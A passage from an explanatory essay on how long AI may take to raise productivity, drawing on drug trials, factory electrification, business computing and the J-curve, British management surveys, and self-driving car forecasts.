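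The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, though, because many unvaccinated people fall ill within months in a pandemic, so a trial soon shows whether a vaccine works. A treatment with a strong effect can be tested on fewer patients, but doctors may still have to watch them for just as long, especially to find rare side effects. The problem is worst for ageing, which takes decades, and Amodei acknowledges that researchers would need faster ways to measure it.

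### An AI-designed drug in trials

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal form of lung scarring, shows how long the steps of drug development currently take. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) says the company usually finds a molecule ready for the final tests before human trials in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods.

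In an early trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. These results are encouraging, but each of the trial's four groups was small. The Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, should enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose that month, so even that patient will not finish treatment until September 2027.

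Suppose that finding a molecule normally takes three years and everything after it takes ten, including a 52-week treatment period that better chemistry cannot shorten. Reducing the first stage to 15 months would make the whole process only 1.16 times as fast, and finding the molecule instantly would make it 1.3 times as fast.

AI could still produce many more drugs without shortening a single trial, if it chose better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds and AI raised that to one in five, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many treatments. We can't tell from rentosertib whether this will happen, because one drug is weak evidence about a success rate. If a higher share of AI-designed drugs passed their large trials, that would be much stronger evidence than faster discovery that AI will soon transform medicine.

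### Who checks the extra research

The people who decide which results deserve attention are another bottleneck in science. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argues that benchmarks have kept AI papers easy to judge, because a paper whose method beats the best previous score is probably good. He thinks this has narrowed what researchers work on. If they relied less on benchmarks, as he recommends, judging each paper would take much more work. He also expects evaluation to take up a growing share of researchers' effort as AI does more of the building.

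AI could add to the work of checking papers by making them quicker to write. If the number of papers doubles and the time people have for checking stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention, or half of them wait to be checked.

AI could also help with the checking, for example by looking for statistical errors or missing references. Narayanan supports automating the mundane parts of peer review so that reviewers have more time for judgement, but he calls full automation a trap because scientists would give up control over the direction of research. He also argues that human understanding is part of the purpose of science, so a result that nobody understands is unfinished.

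This kind of limit depends on what people choose, so a more capable model would not necessarily remove it. But competition may make that choice hard to maintain. A company that wants a better battery may not care whether anyone understands why it works, as long as it passes the tests. The human share of the work is therefore likely to shrink sooner in industrial research, where tests can show whether a product works, than in fields where people want the explanation itself.

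## Estimating the delay from factory electrification

The formulas in the last section give the size of a gain once people have changed how they work, but not when the gain will occur. Forecasters usually estimate the delay from earlier technologies. The most common comparison is with American factories, which began using electric power in the late nineteenth century but made their largest productivity gains in the 1920s.

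An **adoption lag** is the time between a technology's first working use and a stated level of use or effect. To measure one, a forecaster has to choose the starting event and the level of use or effect that marks the end. Edison opened central power stations in 1881, but they supplied electric lighting (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). The first all-electric textile mill began operating in South Carolina in 1894 (Damron, 2025, *Gains from Factory Electrification*). *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) gives the earliest date for productivity gains, finding them by 1900 in places near hydroelectric plants.

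| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Central power stations open, 1881 | Electricity supplies nearly 80% of factory power, 1929 | 48 years |
| Central power stations open, 1881 | Electricity supplies half of factory power, 1919 | 38 years |
| First all-electric textile mill, 1894 | Electricity supplies half of factory power, 1919 | 25 years |
| First all-electric textile mill, 1894 | Productivity gains near hydroelectric plants, 1900 | 6 years |

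All four lags describe the same technology in the same country. Someone choosing a site for a mill in 1894 needed the shortest lag, while someone forecasting national growth needed one of the longer ones. In an AI forecast, the lag should end when the predicted consequence occurs. Forecasters should also choose its starting point carefully, because a model may pass a test years before there is a product that a hospital can buy.

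### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts called line shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners built factories on many floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if workers then had to carry materials back and forth.

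The simplest way to electrify was to replace the engine with an electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. This could save money on power, but Damron cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even free electricity would have cut those costs by at most 3%.

Many factories then adopted **group drive**, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft that powered a group of related machines. Owners often just added the motors to their existing equipment. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that group drive remained popular until the 1920s, when more factories switched to **unit drive**, which gave each machine its own motor.

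Unit drive let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. Materials could move in a line through a single-storey building, whose walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support the shafts. Workers could also repair or move equipment in one department without stopping the whole factory. The potential savings were much larger than those on power, since moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron cites.

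Damron tested some of these explanations with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and their extra machinery and power explained little of the gain. The records do not describe the layout of the mills, but Damron concludes by elimination that the electrified mills must have rearranged their machines. This fits his finding that mills running only on electricity had a much larger advantage than those that also kept steam or water power.

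### Fitting an S-shaped curve

The share of people or firms using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the method to a 1957 study of hybrid corn. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

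share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the final share, m is the year in which use reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. If K is 100%, ln(share / (1 − share)) rises by r every year, so two observations are enough to calculate r.

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over 50% in 1919. The log-odds are −2.94 at 5% and 0 at 50%, so they rose by 2.94 in 20 years, which gives a logistic growth rate r of about 0.147 per year. Growth from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds from −2.20 to 2.20, which takes 4.39 / 0.147, or about 30 years. The curve reaches 10% in 1904 and 90% in 1934.

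| Year | Actual electric share | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| About 1889 | Well under 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1899 | 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | 11% | 10% |
| About 1914 | 38% | 32% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 81% |

The actual shares come from David and from David and Wright. The curve fits them well from 1899 onwards and nearly matches the 1929 share, even though the calculation did not use that year.

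A forecaster at the time would have found this harder. With only the shares for 1899 and 1904, the same method predicts that electricity would reach 50% in 1916, three years too early. With those for 1889 and 1899, it predicts about 1911 at the latest, eight years too early. Small errors in the early shares change the prediction a lot, because an increase from 0.5% to 1% affects it as much as one from 33% to 50%.

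The forecaster would also have had to guess the limit, K. If electricity had been suitable for only 60% of factory power, a curve with that limit, drawn through the same shares for 1899 and 1904, would give 21% in 1909. A curve with a limit of 100% gives 22%. By 1929 the two curves give 57% and 90%. Early growth therefore provides almost no evidence about where growth will stop, which is a serious problem for any forecast that extends the first few years of AI use to the whole economy.

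The estimated speed also depends on what the forecaster counts. In North Carolina, the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Under the formula, going from 10% to 90% takes about 20 years at that rate, a decade less than for the country as a whole. But Damron's figure counts every mill that used any electricity, while the national figure is a share of horsepower. Many of the mills were also new, so their owners had no old engine to replace.

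### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Economists often measure the effect of a technology with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, TFP grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a handful of unrelated inventions is an unlikely explanation. David also found a strong association between the faster growth and the switch to motors on individual machines.

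Part of the delay in the national figures arises because adoption starts slowly. On the curve above, the electric share rises by 0.7 percentage points a year when it is at 5%, and by 3.7 points a year when it is at 50%. If every conversion raised productivity by the same amount, electrification would have added about five times as much to annual growth in 1919 as in 1899. National statistics could have shown almost no gain in 1899 even if every factory that electrified had benefited immediately.

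But the switch to electric power can explain only a small part of the surge if Damron's estimate applies to the whole country. He found that electrification raised a mill's TFP by about 9%. At that rate, the rise in the electric share from 50% to 80% would have raised manufacturing TFP by about 3% over the decade, compared with an actual increase of about 68%.

Some of the difference may come from factories that already had electricity in 1919 and gained more by switching from group drive to unit drive. Cotton mills may also have benefited less than other factories. In other industries, Damron found that electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker, though better-run factories may have electrified first. Even a 30% gain would have added only about 8% over the decade. National studies that Damron cites attribute more to electricity, between a quarter and a half of the decade's TFP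 growth, but that still leaves at least half for other causes.

David and Wright suggest several causes for the surge in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the US in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour, choose workers more carefully and try to keep them. High rates of investment in the 1920s also let companies build new factories designed for electric power. In David and Wright's account, these changes reinforced one another, so it may be impossible to separate their contributions to the surge.

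Other countries provide a partial test. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Capital needed per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group and in almost every US group. In Japan, TFP growth rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%. These similarities support the view that electrification had a real effect, since the three countries differed in many other ways.

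The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from one country to another. Growth accelerated by about five percentage points in the US, two in Japan and just over one in Britain. British wages rose about as fast as American ones, but British industry was losing export markets and had an overvalued currency. David and Wright also think American schools and managers were better prepared for the new factories.

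### Cheap power or new layouts

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam plant costs $100 a day to run, while an electric one costs $70 a day to run and $50 a day to pay for. An owner who already has the steam plant compares $100 with $120 and keeps it. Someone building a new factory has to buy equipment either way. If new steam equipment costs $40 a day to pay for, steam costs $140 a day in total and electricity costs $120, so electricity is cheaper. Electricity can therefore be the better technology for decades before it replaces most of the old equipment.

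Fiszbein and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that electricity was too expensive or unavailable in most places. They used census data on manufacturing in American cities from 1890 to 1940. Industries that needed a lot of power had more to gain from cheap electricity, so the researchers compared how far these industries pulled ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant with how far they did so in counties farther away.

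Fiszbein and colleagues found that by 1900, being near a power plant raised output per worker by 4% in an industry that used a lot of power, relative to one that needed little. The gain reached about 11% by 1920 and then stayed roughly constant. When they ignored location and compared only industries, as earlier researchers had mostly done, the gains did not appear until 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was the price or supply of power rather than the need to reorganise factories.

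The evidence for early gains is weaker for 1900 than for 1920. Fiszbein and colleagues located the plants with a 1912 map, and some of them may not have existed in 1900. When they used only the 44 plants on record in 1900, the results were much noisier, although they still showed gains by 1920. They also had no local data on electricity use before 1920, so they could not check directly whether the industries that gained by 1900 were the ones using electricity.

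However, electricity prices fit their explanation. David reports that the real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories in between were no more likely to electrify than the distant ones.

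Cheap power and new layouts are compatible explanations. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the industries that gained also bought more machinery and employed a wider range of occupations within ten years of electricity's arrival. Reorganisation therefore seems to have been necessary for much of the benefit, but it did not have to take decades. The long national delay came from waiting for cheap power, waiting for old factories to wear out, and redesigning them.

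### Whether adoption lags have shortened

One technology is a poor basis for a general estimate. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including railways, telephones and computers. They define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, and estimate it from the shape of the later growth in use. The average lag was 47 years, which they revised to 45 in the 2010 version.

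Delays vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the earlier version. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance, and differences between countries for 18%. So a forecaster learns more by asking what kind of technology AI is than which country will use it.

Newer technologies have spread faster, and Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration began long before the digital era. Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a lag of 40 years. The older technologies don't have this problem, so lags have probably shortened, though perhaps by less than 35 years.

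These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that arrival dates in rich and poor countries have grown closer together while the intensity of use has grown further apart. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap seems to be closing for technologies invented since 2000.

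The S-curve is also less useful for describing how intensively people use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. A country may have telephones in every town, yet its people may make few calls. AI can reach any country with an internet connection, so its arrival lag could be close to zero, and nearly all of the delay would then be in how much people use it and for what.

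Historical averages may also make a new technology seem more likely to succeed than it is. Researchers choose technologies that became important enough to leave long records, so the averages cover only technologies that eventually spread and can't be used to estimate the chance that a new one will fail.

### Which causes of delay could recur with AI

David originally used the history of the electric motor to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. The economist Jack Triplett objected that the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity, so electricity was a poor guide to the timing. David replied that, by one estimate, the price of computer services fell 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not far from the 7.0% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. He also argued that the pace depends on how easily companies can change everything else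 about production. If he is right, a rapid fall in the price of AI would shorten the delay only until something else became the main obstacle.

David warned against using the comparison to predict the future. He thought it showed that people were too quick to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow. The same caution applies to AI, because someone defending a useless technology could also answer every disappointing statistic by pointing out that electricity took forty years.

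The causes of the electrification delay are a better guide to AI adoption than its length. Distance from a power plant mattered greatly to a factory in 1905 but has no close equivalent for AI used over the internet. A shortage of chips or electricity could still slow AI adoption, mostly by raising the price or limiting total use rather than by leaving whole regions without access.

Durable machinery should also matter less for office work, because a company can pay for an AI model each month without scrapping a building. It will matter more for robots, which may need new production lines. The steam owner's calculation can apply to software too. A bank whose old records system still works will compare the cost of running it with the full cost of buying a replacement and moving its data, and may reasonably keep the old system even if AI works badly with it.

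The need to reorganise work is the cause of delay most likely to recur with AI. A company that gives AI one step of an unchanged process resembles a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its line shafts. It saves something on that step, but the larger gain may require changing who does what and which steps exist. Changing a procedure costs less than rebuilding a factory, but some changes also need the agreement of customers, regulators or staff, which mill owners mostly did not need when they moved their looms.

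Companies that adopt AI later may need less time than the pioneers. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had caught up with American ones in using electric power by the end of the 1930s. Japan had electrified its factories further than the US by 1930, with technology borrowed entirely from abroad. David and Wright explain that followers could copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. A new company can likewise copy a tested way of working with AI, and it has no old process to dismantle.

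Nobody has measured how much of the thirty years from 10% to 90% came from each cause, so a forecaster cannot just subtract the years due to power grids and old machinery. The best available clue comes from the places with cheap power, where gains may have begun by 1900 but took until about 1920 to reach their full size. Falling electricity prices and the replacement of old equipment probably account for some of that time, so twenty years is better treated as an upper limit on how long reorganisation took.

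## Estimating the delay from business computing

Business computing is a closer comparison for AI than the electric motor, because most companies could install computers without putting up a new building. Even so, its effect on national productivity took decades to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox.

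Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew by only about 1.5% a year for two decades, while computers were spreading. Growth returned to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell to about 1.3%. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) also slowed, from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. If the faster rate had continued, US output at the end of 2017 would have been about 17% higher with the same labour and capital.

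The lag to the acceleration of 1995 was 24 years counting from the first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, or 14 years counting from the IBM personal computer, which went on sale in 1981. A forecaster who extended the slow growth of 1987 would have missed the boom. The boom also ended, so a forecast that extended the growth of 2000 would have been wrong within five years.

### Explanations for the delay

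Companies may at first have had too few computers to add much to growth. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income times its own growth rate. If computers account for 1% of income and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. At 4.3%, the share Jones and Tonetti report for about 2000, the same growth in the stock adds nearly 0.9 points. This increase could explain much of the acceleration in output per hour, but not fast TFP growth, because TFP growth is what remains after statisticians have allowed for the extra computers.

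A small stock of computers helps explain why firms could benefit before gains were visible nationally. In *Beyond Computation*, a 2000 review, Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude that the link between computers and higher productivity emerged well before national productivity growth accelerated.

Their review also finds that the benefits of computers are often unusually hard to measure. A bank that lets customers withdraw cash at midnight provides a better service, but official statistics may record little extra output. However, mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in growth only if it gets worse. If statisticians miss 5% of output every year, they understate its level but still get its growth rate right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Syverson suggesting that errors in measuring quality, prices and the benefits of digital goods are too small to explain the slowdown after 2004.

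The gains may also have come from only a few industries. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth like yeast, which raises the whole economy evenly, from growth like mushrooms, which spring up in scattered places. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) contrasts the yeast-like growth of the 1920s with the mushroom-like growth Harberger found in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the acceleration after 1995 to six sectors, including retail, wholesale and computer manufacturing.

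The gains could be uneven because reorganisation was slow and some industries changed how they worked sooner than others, or because computers were much more useful in some industries than in the rest. The slowdown after 2004 is harder to explain if the other industries only needed more time.

### Evidence from firms that reorganised

Comparisons between firms can test the reorganisation explanation, which national figures can't separate very well from the others. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) combined survey answers from about 400 large American firms with records of each firm's computers and output. The survey, from 1995 and 1996, covered how the firms organised work, for example whether they used teams and how many decisions they left to employees.

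Bresnahan and colleagues looked for complementarity, meaning that computers are worth more to a firm that has also reorganised. If so, firms with more computers should be more likely to reorganise, and firms that do both should produce more than the two separate effects would predict. They found both patterns for computers, reorganised work, and new products and services. Firms that adopted these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers.

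AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. That figure alone is weak evidence of complementarity, because it could be the sum of two unrelated benefits. Stronger evidence is that firms could end up worse off if they bought computers but kept their old ways of working.

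These comparisons don't prove that reorganisation caused the gains. Firms chose whether to reorganise, and a good management team might buy computers, delegate decisions and raise productivity in other ways.

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) examined how long the gains took at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. It compared changes in each firm's computers with changes in its productivity over one year and over five to seven years. Computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment would over one year, and up to five times as much over the longer periods. An earlier draft based on 600 firms, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, put the increase at two to five times.

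Reorganisation could plausibly explain the difference, since a firm has time to change its procedures in seven years but probably not in one. Some of the difference could also come from errors in the records of firms' computers, which can hide the small real change in a single year but matter less when the real change is large. The study still suggests that a firm with working computers may need five years or more to get most of the benefit.

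### What a resource-planning system costs

The adoption of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software shows what firms have to do in those years. ERP software puts a company's orders, stock, purchasing, payroll and accounts into one shared system. A 1998 survey by the research firm Forrester put the typical cost of adopting such a system at $20.5 million. Hardware accounted for less than 4%, and software licences and development for another 16%. Most of the remaining 80% (about $16 million) went on designing new procedures and training people to follow them. Free hardware and software would therefore have cut the typical bill by only about a fifth.

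The work is expensive because departments that share a system have to agree on definitions. Suppose a sales department counts an order as complete when the goods leave the warehouse, while the accounts department waits for payment. Each can manage with its own records, but a common database needs one definition. Someone has to choose it, since better software doesn't settle which department should give way. They then have to convert the old records and teach both departments the new rule.

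Workers' old habits can also delay the benefits of new equipment after a company has bought it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical products manufacturer, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought flexible computer-controlled machines so it could make a wider range of products. Its workers had learned on the old machines to avoid stopping to change products, and they ran the new ones the same way, so the company gained little flexibility. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with hand-picked young workers. The improvement was so large that they ordered the factory's windows painted black to keep competitors from seeing in.

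### A firm that redesigns its work

Spending on training and redesign is a **complementary investment**, which a firm has to make before a technology yields a return. Much of it creates what economists call intangible assets, such as a better procedure or a workforce that knows how to use a system. Accountants usually treat the cost as a current expense, so the firm appears to be using labour without producing anything.

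Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures and train their colleagues. It can't use the new procedures until they are complete. In year 3, the ten return to production, and all 100 workers together make 106 units.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers on redesign and training | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Productivity with the hidden asset counted |
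|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 106 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

In years 1 and 2, recorded productivity is 10% lower than in year 0. But the ten workers are producing something useful, and if we value it at the output the firm gives up, total production is still 100.

In year 3, recorded productivity is 6% higher than at the start and 18% higher than the year before. Both figures overstate the gain, because the firm now has an extra asset that cost 20 units to build. Suppose this asset has to earn 4 units a year to cover its wear and a normal return. Four of the six extra units then pay for the earlier investment, and only two are a true gain in productivity.

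The firm lost 20 units of output and now gains six a year, so it doesn't recover the loss until year 6. The dip in national output would be much shallower, because firms start at different times. If a tenth of all firms were at the redesign stage in a given year, national output would be only 1% lower.

### Deriving the productivity J-curve

Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the productivity J-curve and derive it from the usual way of calculating TFP growth:

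measured TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Let Y be recorded output and I the recorded investment in a new technology. Suppose each dollar of I comes with m dollars of unrecorded investment in training and redesign. Standard statistics then omit two things.

Measured output omits the hidden assets, worth mI, that firms produce. If investment I grows at rate g(I), this omission lowers measured TFP growth by (mI/Y) × g(I), where Y is output.

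They also miss some input, because hidden assets from earlier years are helping to make today's goods. In the model, the income of workers and owners of capital must equal the value of everything the economy produces. Adding mI to output therefore adds mI to the income of capital. If the capital stock grows at a rate g(K), leaving out this input raises measured TFP growth by (mI/Y) × g(K). Putting the two errors together gives

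true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (mI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))

When a technology is new, investment in it usually grows faster than the stock of capital, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment slows while the stock is still growing, and measured growth is too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms keep making large hidden investments.

For example, let recorded investment be 1% of output and m be 9. If investment grows by 15% a year and capital by 5%, statistics understate TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth later falls to 2%, they overstate it by about 0.3 points.

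m is hard to estimate because nobody records the hidden assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market, reasoning that investors will pay for a trained workforce even if it doesn't appear in the accounts. They rely on an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer capital is associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so the plausible range is about $4 to $20.

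Using a value of $10, their 2018 draft finds that hidden investment connected with software and hardware became noticeable only in the 1990s. The J-curve therefore does little to explain the paradox Solow described in 1987, although the paper presents that paradox as an example of one. Reorganisation could still have delayed the gains in the 1980s, but the hidden spending on it was too small to distort national statistics much.

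The J-curve also doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004. In the draft, the correction raises TFP growth from 1.63% to 2.53% a year for 1995 to 2004 and from 0.40% to 0.85% for 2005 to 2017. With the correction, growth falls by 1.68 percentage points between the two periods, compared with 1.23 without it. The correction mainly affects the level of productivity. In a revised version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put TFP 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

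### What would count against a J-curve

An obvious objection is that defenders of the J-curve can use it to excuse any disappointing figure. They can attribute low productivity growth to firms building hidden assets, and high growth to firms now benefiting from those assets.

The formula can rule out hidden assets as the explanation for weak productivity growth. Research and development (R&D) comes with hidden assets worth roughly one to two dollars for every dollar in the accounts, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that these have almost no effect on measured productivity because R&D investment has grown steadily for decades. Their method also made the productivity slowdown after 2004 larger, although it could have explained the slowdown away.

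The method's reliance on share prices is a more serious weakness. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method counts their optimism as hidden capital. It may do the same with profits that come from a lack of competition. A stock market bubble could therefore make a J-curve appear when firms have built very little hidden capital.

Anyone who blames weak productivity on a J-curve should be able to say how much unrecorded investment that explanation requires. If output is 1% lower than expected and recorded investment in the technology is only 0.1% of output, firms would have to be spending ten unrecorded dollars for every recorded one to account for the whole shortfall. Surveys of training, consultants' fees and staff time could estimate how much they actually spend. If the surveys found only one or two unrecorded dollars for every recorded one, the J-curve could explain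 only a small part of the shortfall.

The later rise provides another test. Firms that spent heavily on reorganisation should move ahead of similar firms that did not, probably within the five to seven years over which Brynjolfsson and Hitt found the larger gains. National productivity growth should also look unusually strong once investment slows. If neither happens, the spending probably created little of value. The forecaster should set the dates for this test in advance.

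### Management and AI adoption in Britain

Recent British evidence suggests that how a company is run also affects whether it adopts AI. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a government survey that scores firms' management practices from 0 to 1, based on how they solve problems, track performance, set targets, and train and promote staff. It compared scores from 2020 with AI use in 2023 at 1,292 firms that either used AI or considered it applicable but had not tried it.

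Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, even after allowing for size, age, industry, region and productivity. Firms that scored one standard deviation (0.16) higher on management were about four percentage points more likely to use AI. Roughly a third of the firms in the comparison used it, so the effect is moderate, and the whole model explains only about 2% of the variation in adoption. Coyle and colleagues presented slightly higher estimates in September 2026.

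The scores date from before the release of ChatGPT, so the use of generative AI can't have caused them. Something else could still have caused both good management and early adoption. Coyle and colleagues argue against this because the score did not significantly predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. It did predict the use of cloud computing, but less than half as strongly as it predicted early adoption of generative AI. If well-run firms were just keener on technology, the score should have predicted all of these.

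Tracking performance and setting targets predicted AI use most clearly. A firm that already measures how long it takes to answer a customer can tell whether a chatbot helps. Coyle and colleagues also acknowledge a less attractive explanation, that firms already inclined to monitor their staff may want AI for more monitoring.

Among firms with several sites, those that made all decisions about new products at headquarters were about six percentage points less likely to use AI. This resembles the earlier American finding about computers and decentralised work. Staff at individual sites may be better at spotting uses for AI, but firms that give their sites some say may also differ in other ways. A franchise, for example, may let its branches experiment with many things besides AI.

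The study provides little evidence about the half of surveyed firms that called AI "not applicable", because the main comparison excludes them. Some may have been right, but badly run firms may also be worse at noticing where AI could help. If so, the comparison understates the importance of management. It also measures only whether a firm used AI, so a company with one chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised around the technology.

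In *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) conclude that British policymakers should help firms improve how they are run. This would take a long time to increase AI adoption, and it may be unnecessary if management mattered in 2023 mainly because AI was new. Most of the surveyed firms already used cloud computing and specialised software, which suppliers had had years to make easier to adopt. The government has run the management survey every three years since 2017. If the link between management and AI adoption weakens in the next wave as more firms adopt AI, novelty will be the better explanation, and poor management will be a weaker reason to expect a long delay.

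## Estimating the delay from self-driving cars

Electric motors and office computers worked well long before they raised national productivity. But for most of the years when people complained that self-driving cars were late, the cars could not drive safely without someone ready to take over. Once they could, use grew quickly, and the largest American service went from 10,000 rides a week to 500,000 in under three years. Forecasters can therefore learn about two delays from self-driving cars, one before a capability is reliable enough to use and one after.

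### Forecasts from 2012 to 2020

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, was driving selected families around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel |
| 2016: Ford plans to mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford had no such car in 2021 and stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
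| 2016: Lyft president John Zimmer expects self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| 2019: Elon Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

These four forecasts are famous failures, made by people with cars or shares to sell, so they don't show what a careful forecaster would have said. But all of them were specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike most forecasts about truck drivers.

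In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave heavy truck driving a 79% probability of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. They were forecasting what machines could do, though many readers took the figure as a forecast of lost jobs. White House economists estimated in 2016 that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs, but did not say when. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to 2.2 million in 2024.

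That increase shows that predictions of mass unemployment among truckers by 2024 were wrong. It is weak evidence about whether driverless trucks would cause mass unemployment, because none were in commercial service until Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Nobody has yet been able to test whether the capability leads to job losses.

### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

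| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, holds a desert race of about 140 miles for driverless vehicles. The best one covers less than eight |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish the second race |
| 2007 | Six teams finish a DARPA course with traffic and junctions |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving project |
| 2015 | A Google car takes a blind man through Austin with nobody else inside |
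| 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver is not watching the road |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix |
| 2023 | A car run by Cruise, part of General Motors, drags an injured pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspends the company's driverless permits |
| 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

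Waymo has expanded quickly since then. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, put the fleet at at least 3,800 cars at that time, with about two-thirds of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. By November the fleet had reached 4,488, according to recall filings cited by FutureSearch, a forecasting site.

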